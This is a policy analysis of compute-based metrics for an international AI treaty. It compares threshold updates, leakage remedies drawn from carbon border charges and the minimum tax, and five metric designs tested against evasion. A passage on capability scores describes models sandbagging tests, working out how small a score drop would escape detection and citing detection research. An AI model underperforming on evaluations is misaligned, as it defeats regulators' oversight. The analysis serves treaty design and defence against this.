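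A treaty body could also draw the threshold at random, say between 8 and 12, after states have filed their figures. A state at 9 would then have a 25% chance of heavier duties, and a state at 12 would be certain to have them. On average, this works like a gradual scale between 8 and 12. But governments couldn't plan, and the same figure could bring heavier duties one year but not the next. Random inspection of states between 8 and 10 would be easier to defend, because only the inspection would depend on chance.

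Discretion is more flexible than a lottery and easier to contest. The European Commission can apply the AI Act's stricter duties to a model below the compute threshold. According to Heim and Koessler, it should first weigh factors such as the quality of the training data and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A company can challenge the Commission in court, but a state that disagreed with a treaty body might leave the treaty. The deficit rules also suggest that large states would get gentler treatment.

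### Why thresholds age

Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency improves sixfold each year. At that rate, the duty threshold would have to fall from 10 to about 1.7 within a year to represent the same capability.

Heim and Koessler treat the efficiency gain as an upper limit on how fast the threshold should fall, since society may learn to cope with a given level of capability and some models may turn out to be harmless. Efficiency also brings that capability within reach of start-ups and universities, so a lower threshold could burden many small developers. Cheaper chips further increase the number of these developers without making a model of a given size any riskier.

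In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models would exceed fixed compute thresholds. In April 2025, about 30 public models exceeded 10^25 operations and two exceeded 10^26. Kumar and Manning expected 103 to 306 models above the lower threshold and 45 to 148 above the higher one by the end of 2028. They extrapolated from public estimates of compute. Kaplan has since said such estimates are typically too high for Claude models, so the true counts may be lower. A fixed threshold can still cover more and more ordinary models while missing efficient ones that are more dangerous.

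### Three ways to update a threshold

A treaty can use a formula to lower its compute threshold without new negotiation. The simplest formula divides the threshold by an assumed efficiency gain each year, but any error in that assumption compounds. If the treaty assumes a sixfold annual gain and the real one is threefold, the threshold will be four times too low after two years. States would also know the date of each cut and could rush training runs through before it.

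Alternatively, the formula could follow the largest training run. Kumar and Manning estimate that a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year. This would keep the regulator's workload stable, but the risk from models below the threshold could grow. If the largest runs grew fourfold a year, as they had for over a decade when Heim and Koessler wrote, and efficiency improved sixfold, a model just under next year's threshold would be equivalent to one trained this year with 24 times the current threshold. A national version, such as a threshold at three-quarters of the highest state's total, would keep the top state in the heavier tier however much it cut its total, and so give it no reason to cut.

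An expert body can take account of new evidence, including capability tests. Heim and Koessler recommend checking at least every couple of months whether a threshold needs to change. But it is hard to get the body to act and its members to accept the result. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, instructs the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but by April 2026 the Commission hadn't committed to an update. President Biden's executive order told the Commerce Department to update its thresholds regularly, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that President Trump revoked the order when he took office.

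Under SB 53, as enacted, California's technology department is to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure of 10^26. All three laws apply to models or developers, so their numbers can't serve as a threshold for a state's total, but treaty negotiators would also have to decide who may change the number.

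Formal amendment gives each government the most control but is by far the slowest option. Countries agreed on new Kyoto targets for 2013 to 2020 in December 2012, but the amendment did not take effect until December 31, 2020, the last day it covered, because too few countries had ratified it before then. With a sixfold gain each year, a compute threshold would be off by a factor of more than 1.6 million after eight years.

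The Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging gases has a faster procedure, in which a two-thirds vote can tighten the limits on gases the treaty already covers if members fail to reach consensus. The change binds all members about six months later without ratification. An AI treaty could use a formula as the default and let an expert committee depart from it by up to a factor of three, while larger departures would need a Montreal-style vote. States would then know roughly what to expect, and a government would have to win a vote, rather than just delay one, to keep an outdated threshold.

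## Handling states that stay outside the treaty

Even with perfect measurement, a treaty may not reduce risk if training moves to a state that has no duties under it. Suppose the heavier duties lead a developer in A to cancel a 4-unit run, and a company in state D, which hasn't joined, trains a model of the same size for the developer's former customers. A's figure falls from 12 to 8 and D's rises from 0 to 4, so the leakage rate is 100%. The treaty body may know about D's increase, but D has no obligations to it.

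Members could charge for D's activity when they import its products, as the EU does for carbon. They could require their own companies to meet the duties that D doesn't impose, much as the global minimum tax tops up the tax on profits in low-tax countries. Or they could deny D trade, chips and other benefits until it accepts the rules.

### The EU's carbon border charge

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) makes importers pay roughly what a European producer would have paid for the same emissions. It covers cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. From October 2023 importers only had to report emissions, and the charge itself began on January 1, 2026. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025), it will reach the full EU carbon price in 2034. It works in four steps:

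1. The importer registers with a national authority, unless it brings in no more than 50 tonnes of covered goods a year.
2. It works out the emissions from making the goods, using either verified figures from the producer or default values.
3. It subtracts an amount that matches the free allowances European producers still receive, multiplies the rest by the EU carbon price, and deducts any carbon price the producer paid at home.
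4. It buys certificates to cover the result and hands them in the following year. The first deadline is September 30, 2027, and the penalty is €100 for each tonne of emissions without a certificate, according to Mondaq's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism CBAM first release of CBAM certificate price*.

For one tonne of goods, the formula that EUROMETAL's *European Commission provides critical CBAM cost component* describes comes to

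charge = (E − B × f) × P − C

where E is the emissions from making the goods, B is the EU's benchmark for them, f is the share of free allowances that remains, P is the carbon price and C is what the producer has already paid. The share f starts at 97.5% in 2026 and falls to zero in 2034. Certificates cost about €75 in the first half of 2026, according to Ireland's EPA's *CBAM Certificates*. Take a tonne of steel that caused 2.5 tonnes of emissions, with an invented benchmark of 1.4. The charge is about €85 in 2026 and would be about €188 in 2034 at the same price. If the exporter's government had collected €50 of its own on that steel, the EU would collect €138. A foreign government can therefore keep money that would otherwise go to Europe by pricing carbon itself.

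The EU's carbon charge on imports covers mostly basic materials, so a firm can lightly process steel outside Europe and import the product without paying. Exporters can also reduce the charge by misstating their emissions or by using more scrap metal, because the rules exclude emissions from making the original metal. A compute total can similarly miss the training of a teacher model. The Commission wrote in December 2025 that these problems hadn't yet materialised, but importers weren't paying anything then.

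A year later, EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to add 417 products made largely of steel or aluminium from 2028. The Commission had counted more than 2,400 goods that contain covered materials. The deal still needs formal adoption. It includes an emergency brake for price shocks. *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension* (Silva, 2026) quotes an industry specialist who says the brake requires prices 62% above their five-year average for six months. The EU could use it for up to one year in ten.

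### Sending clean goods to Europe and dirty goods elsewhere

Exporters can lower the charge without lowering emissions by changing which goods they send to Europe, a practice called resource shuffling. Suppose a country makes 10 million tonnes (Mt) of steel a year. Half comes from clean plants that emit 0.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, and half from dirty plants that emit 2.5, for a total of 15 Mt of carbon dioxide. The country sells 2 Mt of steel to Europe, half from each kind of plant, and importers owe the charge on 3 Mt of emissions. If all the steel sent to Europe comes from clean plants instead, importers owe the charge on 1 Mt. The country still emits 15 Mt, because customers elsewhere now buy the dirty steel.

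Indian trade data show what could be the start of such shuffling. *Early signs that the EU carbon border adjustment mechanism is reshaping EU–India steel trade* (Vriz, Cojoianu and colleagues, 2026) matched Indian steelmakers' export records with independent estimates of their emissions. During the reporting phase, before anyone had to pay, high-emission firms sharply cut their exports to the EU while low-emission firms maintained theirs. The paper describes this as in line with the EU's intentions, but it reduces world emissions only if the high-emission firms made less steel or cleaned up their plants, rather than shuffling their exports to other buyers.

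A country gains little from shuffling if its producers are all similar. *CBAM impact on US trade* (2025), by the research group Sandbag, estimated that shuffling would reduce the yearly charge on American goods only from €351 million to €347 million, because American flat steel already has low emissions. The December deal gives the Commission stronger powers against "harmful resource shuffling". These powers will be hard to use because an exporter that ships its cleanest steel to Europe is doing what the charge encourages.

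A developer in D could do something similar by selling a carefully tested model in member states and keeping a riskier one for itself or for customers elsewhere. A charge on each model sold in member states would miss the riskier one. To prevent this, members would have to consider everything the developer trains, or everything D allows.

### What an AI import would be

The closest thing to an AI import is paid access to a foreign model over the internet. Members could regulate it through the cloud companies, payment firms and app stores that deliver it, rather than at customs. It is much less clear how to set the charge. Producing each tonne of steel causes emissions, but a developer trains a model once, however many people use it. A charge on a 4-unit run would be tiny if it were spread over a billion requests, but would amount to a ban if the first customer had to pay it in full.

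Members would do better to make access conditional on the treaty's safety duties. The condition should apply to the service as well as to training, as a case described by Lancieri and colleagues shows. Google scanned books for Google Books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defence in copyright law, and then made the service available in Europe. European copyright law didn't apply to the scanning, which Lancieri and colleagues liken to training.

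Model weights, the parameters that make up a finished model, are harder to control. When a developer releases them openly, there is no sale on which members could impose a charge. Members could forbid cloud companies from hosting the model, but anyone with enough chips could still download and run it. Lancieri and colleagues point to online gambling, which some countries ban and try to block, but blocking it is difficult and has side effects for the rest of the internet.

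A border charge probably can't cover products built with AI, because a car designed with a model from D looks like any other car. The EU had the same problem with electricity. It charges for imported power, but the Commission didn't consider charging for goods made with it, because virtually all goods use electricity and nobody could work out the share in each. AI is becoming a similarly general input.

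Even a perfect border charge would affect only what D sells. If a model in D escaped human control or helped someone there make a biological weapon, it could harm member states that had never bought anything from D.

### Topping up what the host leaves out

Tax authorities face a form of leakage in which companies shift profits while moving very little of their business. A company can record profits in a low-tax country by having its subsidiary there own a patent and charge the rest of the group for using it. *The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2023) estimates, by comparing profits with wages, that multinationals shift 36% of the profits they make outside their home countries to tax havens. In havens, foreign-owned firms reported far more profit for each dollar of wages than local firms did, while in high-tax countries they reported less. The estimate treats the excess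 in havens as shifted, so it would be too high if some of those firms really were more profitable. A similar comparison could flag a state that has enormous training runs but few AI researchers, although it would also flag any country that rents out data centres.

More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a global minimum tax, known as Pillar Two, for multinationals with revenue of at least €750 million. Tax authorities calculate the effective rate a company pays on its profits in each country where it operates. If the rate is below 15%, they can collect the difference. The host country can collect first, through its own top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can, followed by other countries where the group operates.

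Suppose a company records a profit of 100 in a host country. The table leaves out a deduction for staff and physical assets.

| Host's tax rate | Do other countries top up? | Host collects | Parent's country collects | Company pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | No | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 5% | No | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 5% | Yes | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 15% | Yes | 15 | 0 | 15 |

Without a top-up, a company with a profit of 100 saves 10 if the host taxes it at 5% instead of 15%, so the host can attract profits it would otherwise never have taxed. With a top-up, the company pays 15 in either case, so the low rate no longer attracts anybody and the host gives up 10 to the parent's country. The host does better by raising its rate to 15%, even if it never signed the agreement.

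An AI treaty could work the same way. If the duties on a training run cost 20 to meet and D imposes only 5 of that cost, A's government could make its own developers meet the other 15 wherever they train, for example through outside audits and safety tests. Moving to D would then save them nothing, though they might still move there for its chips. D would have less incentive to enforce the duties itself than a host has in the tax case, because it loses no revenue when A inspects. A treaty could restore that incentive by attaching a fee to each unit and letting the host keep it if the host enforces the duties.

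The metric can follow the same principle by counting a run toward the parent's state whenever the host has no heavier duties. If one of A's developers moved a 4-unit run to D, or to B, which is a member but below the duty threshold, A would stay at 12 units. Drafters should therefore make the top-up depend on the host's duties rather than its membership.

This wouldn't cover a company founded in D by people from D. Members could impose the missing duties on it only if it wanted to do business in their territory.

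A powerful state can also pressure others into exempting its companies from a top-up, as the United States did with the minimum tax. In 2025 the US Congress drafted a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies, then dropped it when other large economies agreed in principle to an exemption. The exemption followed in January 2026. Host countries can still collect their own top-up taxes from American groups, but other governments can't make up the difference when a host doesn't. A parliamentary committee put the cost to Britain at about £600 million a year, leaving £1.6 billion, according to Morning Star's *Britain losing £600m a year from US exemption* (2026). That is more than a quarter of what Britain would otherwise have collected. The same exemption in an AI treaty would be far more damaging, since most of the AI computing added since 2022 is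 in the United States.

### Certifying states and withholding trade

Because sellers can shuffle products, members might do better to judge the whole state. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than individual companies or models. The organization would check whether a state had put international safety standards into its law and could enforce them. National regulators would deal with the companies, so developers wouldn't have to show their secrets to foreign inspectors.

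Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states advanced chips. To keep its own certificate, a state would have to write these restrictions into its law. This requirement is clever because international penalties usually fail when each government hopes another will impose them, whereas these would apply unless governments acted to stop them. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the rule could also cause the system to collapse, since if one key market left, others might abandon the restrictions.

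There are precedents for putting pressure on countries that fall short of international standards. The United States can bar airlines from countries that don't meet international aviation standards. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, publicly lists countries with weak controls. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, but note that its effect on money laundering is hard to assess. AI certification could have a similar problem, since a state could pass a law to win a certificate and then barely enforce it.

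Few states could pass a test based on compute today. Of the 20 middle powers in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, only the EU and South Korea combine a definition of the models they regulate with a numerical trigger. Certification wouldn't replace the national metric, because a certified state could still train a large share of the world's most dangerous models. Certification also leaves out military AI.

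The proposed import ban would face the problem of tracing AI in ordinary goods, and Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical products. The economist William Nordhaus avoided the equivalent problem for carbon in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of his club would agree on a minimum carbon price and charge the same small tariff on all imports from non-members, whatever their carbon content. In his model, no group that made more than minimal cuts held together without a penalty, but a small tariff was enough to sustain a large group. The tariff worked less well when the club required a very high carbon price, because countries then saved more by staying out.

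Suppose an AI club puts a 3% tariff on state D, which exports goods worth 1,000 a year to members and bears the tariff's full cost of 30. D should join if the treaty's obligations would cost it less than 30, and stay out and pay the tariff if they would cost more. The tariff puts the most pressure on small trading countries that might host training for others. It would put much less pressure on a state with a big home market and an AI industry that it considers vital to its security.

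### American threats against host states

The United States already threatens to penalise states that let others evade its rules. In its November 2026 rule on rented chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security promises to watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It will consider restricting imports from them, requiring new licences for chip exports and downgrading their status under US export controls. It may also put foreign companies or people involved on its Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology, or temporarily ban exports to them.

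The threats give host governments a reason to check who owns a data centre's customers, which a parent rule alone doesn't. They may have led Malaysia to cooperate quickly, but the country also needs American chips and might have cooperated anyway. The agency hasn't yet punished a country under the rule. A treaty would also need an agreed test for whether a country is tolerating evasion, such as whether it refuses to answer repeated questions about a named site. Without such a test, members could accuse any rival of tolerating evasion.

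### Objections

Trade law limits what treaty members can do. Trager and colleagues argue that World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements allow restrictions that protect life or essential security, provided they aren't arbitrary or disguised protectionism. A WTO panel might consider how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it, how far it restricts trade, and whether a milder measure is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think controls based on agreed international standards would probably pass. They seem right about a ban on an untested model. A ban on every product designed with uncertified AI would be harder to defend, because members could restrict the models instead. Nordhaus accepted that his uniform tariff would require changes to trade law.

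Retaliation may matter more than any ruling. Branger and Quirion wrote in 2013 that a carbon border charge might persuade countries to join a climate coalition or might start a trade war. With the minimum tax, the threat of retaliation was enough to win an exemption. Lancieri and colleagues expect neither the United States nor the EU to succeed in imposing its AI rules on the world, because other countries have too much at stake. Members can lower the risk by starting with a group large enough to make retaliation expensive. Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a small group and expanding it, which would be quicker but would offer less protection in the first years.

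Poorer countries object that they have to pay for rules they didn't write. The Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU’s Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026) describes repeated protests from India and South Africa, and a renewed dispute at the COP30 climate talks in Brazil. Economic modelling gives their objection some support, because in the studies that Branger and Quirion reviewed, border charges moved part of the cost of climate policy to countries outside the coalition.

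Default values can make this worse. They encourage honest disclosure only if people can realistically prove they deserve a lower figure. BloombergNEF's *EU carbon border tariff is reshaping industrial trade flows* puts the default cost for Indian hot-rolled steel at up to €293 a tonne in 2026, higher than for South Korea or Turkey. Wu (2026) reports in *‘It’s absurd’* that in China, smaller steelmakers with greener technology have often suffered most from the paperwork. For electricity, the Commission found that importers used actual emissions in only about 3% of declarations, partly because the conditions for doing so were strict.

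Supporters of the carbon charge reply that clean producers in poorer countries could gain customers, and that those countries' governments can keep the revenue by taxing carbon at home. The objection is also weaker for AI, since most poor countries train no large models and would owe little beyond a report. Trager and colleagues would have the international body monitor companies for states without their own inspectors and share safe AI technology with those states. But countries could still lose access to cheap open models if members treated those models as uncertified. The Centre for European Reform's *Where extending the EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism does and does not make sense* warns that extending the carbon charge to finished goods risks turning it into protection for European industry. Members with their own AI companies would also be tempted to use the treaty's rules to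 protect them.

Withholding chips is the strongest penalty available, but it depends on a few suppliers. American companies design most of the advanced chips, a Taiwanese company makes most of them, and a Dutch company supplies the most advanced machines for printing them. If one supplier sells what another refuses to, the penalty fails. Trager and colleagues point to existing export control groups, whose members agree not to undercut one another. A state that loses access still has its existing chips, can train better models on them as algorithms improve, and has more reason to build its own chip industry, as China is doing. If the United States stayed outside the treaty, members would have to withhold advanced chips from it, most of which American companies design.

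## Comparing candidate metric designs on one worked example

This section uses the three-state example to compare five of the many designs that drafters could build from the choices described so far. State A starts at 12 units, B at 0 and C at 3. The counting floor is 2 units, and heavier duties apply above 10.

- The site count measures training compute at each site separately and charges the state where the site is.
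- The parent count adds up all the compute that went into one model and charges the state of the developer's ultimate parent.
- The chip count measures how much training the chips on a state's territory could do in a year. A has capacity for 12 units, B for 4 and C for 3, whoever rents the chips.
- The capability score tests each model, works out how much compute a model of that ability would ordinarily have taken, and charges the developer's state.
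- The combined design converts the parent count, chip count and capability score into common units and charges each state the highest of the three.

Each design faces four attempts to get A out of its heavier duties. In the relocation case, one of A's developers trains a 4-unit model on rented chips in B. In the splitting case, the developer divides that run into four 1-unit parts in A, B, C and D, where D is outside the treaty. In the distillation case, the developer replaces the run with a 1-unit student of a teacher model in D, and the student is as capable as the 4-unit model. In the underreporting case, A declares 9 units of training and 9 units of chips when it has 12 of each. The independent estimate is 12, give or take 4, so it can't rule out A's figures. We assume for now that the treaty body can test every model and that nobody cheats on the tests.

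The table gives the charges for A, B and C, in that order.

| Design | Honest | Relocation | Splitting | Distillation | Underreporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site count | 12, 0, 3 | 8, 4, 3 | 8, 0, 3 | 8, 0, 3 | 9, 0, 3 |
| Parent count | 12, 0, 3 | 12, 0, 3 | 12, 0, 3 | 8, 0, 3 | 9, 0, 3 |
| Chip count | 12, 4, 3 | 12, 4, 3 | 12, 4, 3 | 12, 4, 3 | 9, 4, 3 |
| Capability score | 12, 0, 3 | 12, 0, 3 | 12, 0, 3 | 12, 0, 3 | 12, 0, 3 |
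| Combined design | 12, 4, 3 | 12, 4, 3 | 12, 4, 3 | 12, 4, 3 | 12, 4, 3 |

Under the parent count in the distillation case, A has two 4-unit runs left and the 1-unit student is below the floor, so A's charge is 4 + 4 + 0 = 8. The combined design uses the highest of three measures. In the underreporting case, A's measures are 9, 9 and 12, so A's charge is 12. B's are 0, 4 and 0, so B's charge is 4.

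A avoids its heavier duties in all four cases under the site count, in two under the parent count, in one under the chip count, and in none under the capability score or the combined design. But a government that knew which design the treaty used would also look for ways to avoid them beyond these four cases.

### The cheapest way round each single measure

The site count needs no further attack, because renting chips abroad already defeats it.

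Developers can change the parent count by reincorporating. If one of A's developers sets up a new parent company in B, A's figure falls to 8. Manus, a Chinese-founded start-up that builds AI agents, made a similar move for reasons unrelated to the metric. By mid-2025 it had replaced its Beijing-centred structure with a Cayman Islands holding company and an operating company in Singapore, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). It transferred 40 of its 120 staff to Singapore and laid off the rest, so even a test based on where most research staff work would have treated Manus as Singaporean.

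China still had power over the company. In April 2026 it ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, according to Tech Brew's *No exit from Beijing* (2026). Fortune (2026) suggests that Beijing may have acted because the attempt at "Singapore-washing" was so obvious. Semafor reported that China also barred two of the Manus co-founders from leaving the country. By August the Chinese company Tencent was in talks to become the largest shareholder, according to Entrepreneur's *Singapore-Based Manus Is Independent Again*. In little more than a year, a treaty body might have had to consider counting the same company's models against China, Singapore and the United States.

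The Manus case shows that a home government can reach a company that has left, but a government in A's position might not want to. Attributing a company's risk to its old state for several years after it moves is a better safeguard because it doesn't depend on A's cooperation.

A developer can lower its country's chip count by placing chips abroad. If A's developer puts 4 units of capacity in D instead of at home, A's figure falls to 8. This is slower than renting, but companies already build abroad on a large scale. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) lists 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of them by number and 48% by investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share was 56% by value. A territorial chip count would attribute none of this American-operated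 capacity to the United States. The figures are rough, since the data stop in 2024 and projects worth 36% of the total had no identified operator.

The capability score is open to underperformance on tests, and the drop in scores can be tiny. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models on a single capability scale, where o3 scores 2.51 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They also estimated how capability rises with compute among models trained by the same methods. Their result implies

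ratio of compute = e^(difference in capability ÷ 0.168)

A falls to 10 if each of its three 4-unit models looks like a 3.33-unit model, a ratio of 1.2. That takes a drop of 0.168 × ln(1.2), or about 0.03, which is roughly a fifth of the gap between o3 and GPT-5. On the test that Ho and colleagues use as their reference, a model that would otherwise get half the questions right would need to score less than one percentage point lower.

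A loss that small would disappear in ordinary measurement error. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 on its capabilities index, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Judging by OpenAI models that appear on both scales, about 30 points on that index correspond to 1 on the scale of Ho and colleagues. With an interval that wide, a 4-unit model could be measured at anywhere from about 2.5 to 9.6 units. The 0.168 is itself an average across three families of Llama models, whose values ranged from 0.12 to 0.20.

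Detection methods look for much cruder cheating. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a check that psychologists use on people who fake memory loss. Someone who doesn't know the answers should do about as well as chance, so a score well below chance means that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. Small models told to underperform instead favoured particular answer positions, which looks more like ignorance. Researchers can also look for deception in a model's internal activity, but *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that such probes work better on some models than others and generalise poorly between types of deception. The clean row for the capability score in the table therefore depends on the assumption that nobody cheats in the tests, which is the weakest in the comparison.

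### Beating the combined design

Each of these manoeuvres leaves A at 12 under the combined design. Reincorporation doesn't move A's chips, placing chips abroad doesn't change the parent count, and poor test scores affect neither.

Pakistan has used a similar rule for company tax. In most of the years that *Production vs Revenue Efficiency With Limited Tax Capacity* (Best, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2014) covers, companies owed 35% of profit or 0.5% of turnover, whichever was higher. Suppose a company has a turnover of 1,000 and a profit of 30. It owes 10.5, which is 35% of its profit. It can invent costs to cut its reported profit to about 14.3 and its tax to 5. Inventing more costs saves nothing, because it still owes 5 on its turnover.

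Many companies did report profits close to that point, 1.43% of turnover. When Pakistan doubled the turnover rate in 2010, the cluster moved to 2.86%, and it disappeared while the government suspended the turnover tax. Best and colleagues estimate that taxing turnover cut evasion by up to 60–70% of corporate income. About half of all corporations paid on turnover, according to the World Bank's *Optimal tax policy in a high evasion context*.

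This is good evidence that a highest-of-several rule limits how much a state can gain by reporting a false figure. It also suggests that states would take less care over their easier figures until those reached the level of the hardest one. Under the combined design, A would have little reason to report its training honestly as long as its chip count determined its duties, and the treaty body would learn less from the training reports.

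A more serious weakness is that the parent count and the capability score both count against the developer's state, so one reincorporation lowers both. If one of A's developers moves its parent company to D and puts 4 units of chips there too, all three of A's measures fall to 8. Making both moves costs more than any single manoeuvre, and may cost too much for a developer with little to gain. A rule that kept counting the developer against its old state for several years would block this tactic during that time, if it covered capability as well as compute.

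### Data, intrusion and wrongful charges

The combined design can fail to reward a real cut. If A's developer cancels a 4-unit run and leaves the chips idle, the parent count and capability score fall to 8 but the chip count stays at 12. A then keeps its heavier duties even though it made the kind of cut the treaty was meant to achieve. The chip count alone has the same flaw.

A discount for chips that can't be training models would fix this. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes inspectors continuously verifying that hardware stays switched off. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that governments can rule out covert AI development if they account for nearly all chips and verify that those chips are being used for something else. A discount on either basis requires inspectors to have a good deal of access.

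The 4 units that the combined design assigns to B are also hard to defend, because B trains nothing and others rent the chips. In the relocation case, the treaty counts the same computing twice, once in A's 12 units and once in B's 4. If B's data centres grew to 11 units, B would take on heavier duties without training any models. Such hosts would be common, because most frontier developers rent their chips.

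The treaty could credit B when B names the tenant and the treaty body adds the run to the tenant's state. B's figure would fall to 0 and A's would stay at 12. This would give B a reason to identify its tenants and A a reason to dispute a false claim. If the tenant came from D, no member would take over the charge, so B should keep it.

B shouldn't get a deduction merely for stating that its chips serve customers. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2014) studied companies in Ecuador after the tax authority told them it had found undeclared revenue. The companies raised their reported revenue, but for every extra dollar they also reported 96 cents of extra costs, so the authority collected little more tax. A treaty body that verified chips but accepted unverified deductions could expect a similar result.

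Taking the highest of several uncertain figures also causes more false alarms. Suppose a state's true figure is 9 and each measure has a 90% margin of 2 units, with independent errors. The chance of a charge above 10 then rises from about 21% with one measure to about half with three. The treaty body should therefore use a high result to start an inspection, and impose duties only if the state refuses the inspection or the inspectors confirm the result.

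The combined design also needs three sets of data. The parent count requires developers to keep the job-by-job records that Dean and Larsen propose. The capability score requires testers to have access to unreleased models. The chip count requires the treaty body to know where chips are, but public information is much better on who owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (78%) to an owner, but identified the facilities housing only 15%. The search for facilities covered only large ones, so a fuller search would find more.

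Some ways of finding the rest would be more intrusive than others. Satellites need no permission, but survey aircraft need access to a state's airspace, and obtaining power records requires help from electricity companies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter to check that none has become a secret data centre. It describes electricity data as less sensitive than other intelligence and so easier to share.

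A treaty could limit these costs by requiring the full set of records only from states with at least one measure above, say, 5 units. B and C would then file a chip register and a short list of models, and A would undergo the expensive checks.

### Changing the error margin and the counting floor

The table shows the number of cases, out of four, in which A sheds its heavier duties when one assumption changes. The starting assumptions are an error margin of 4 and a floor of 2. A always declares either 9 or the lowest figure that the treaty body can't challenge, whichever is higher.

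| Design | Starting assumptions | Margin of 2 | Margin of 1 | Floor of 0.5 | Floor of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site count | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Parent count | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Chip count | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Capability score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Combined design | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Halving the margin to 2 doesn't change the results. At a margin of 1, underreporting stops working, and the chip count does as well as the capability score and the combined design. Public estimates aren't that accurate yet. Epoch AI puts the capacity of Google's own chips at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with an interval from 3.1 to 4.5 million. Scaled to A's 12 units, the lower end would be about 9.3, which A could declare without contradicting the estimate. It would be harder still to measure the chips of a state that hid them on purpose.

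Lowering the floor to 0.5 restores some of the missing units but never enough to put A over the threshold. In the distillation case, for example, the parent count rises from 8 to 9.

Raising the floor to 5 changes the ranking because none of A's 4-unit models then counts. A has no duties under the site count, parent count or capability score, even when it is honest. The combined design then depends entirely on the chip count, so it also fails in the underreporting case.

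A floor of 5 is less extreme than it may look, because a floor that stays at 2 while algorithms improve has much the same effect on the parent count. The capability score would hold up better if the treaty body kept converting scores at the efficiency of the year the treaty began, but its units would then no longer match those of the parent count. To make them match again, the body would need to know how fast efficiency had improved, and Ho and colleagues can only place that between a factor of 1 and a factor of 50 per year.

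A low floor is practical for models but not for sites. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2028, about twice as many models exceed 10^25 operations as exceed 10^26, so a floor ten times lower would only double the number to track. Smaller sites are much harder to find. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, though this rests on a single study, whose software missed all four smaller sites in its sample. Running all year at 40% of their rated speed, 10,000 H100s could perform about 1.25 units. Inspectors could therefore hope to enforce a floor of 2 units for sites, but not one of 0.5. Koopmanschap and Barten couldn't rule out that a state actively concealing its data centres could hide sites of up to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size could perform 12.5 units a year, more than A's whole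 total.

The combined design ranks first or ties for first throughout, and the site count ranks last or ties for last. The chip count is the steadiest single measure. The capability score drops from joint first to joint last when the floor rises, even if no one cheats in a test. If the combined design isn't feasible for a treaty, the parent count with the chip count as a check is probably the best substitute. It would still miss distillation, so tests of widely used models would be needed as well.

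### A checklist for auditing a proposed metric

1. Relocate a run, split one, distil one and leave one out of the report, then recalculate every state's figure. Nobody should change tier.
2. Cancel a run and recalculate. The figure should fall, including when the chips stay where they are.
3. Find out who supplies each number. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that compute rules in three jurisdictions all relied on self-reported figures.
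4. Compare the error of the independent estimate with the distance between the threshold and the states just above it.
5. Look for the cheapest manoeuvre that lowers several measures at once.
6. Check the counting floor against the compute behind today's strongest models, and the floor for sites against the smallest site that inspectors can find.
7. List the states that would pay for chips or models they don't control, and make sure they have a practical way to clear themselves.
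8. Give the definitions to several experts and see whether they classify the same work alike. Where they can't agree, count the work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, prefer this error because leaving out work that speeds up AI progress does more harm than counting work that doesn't.
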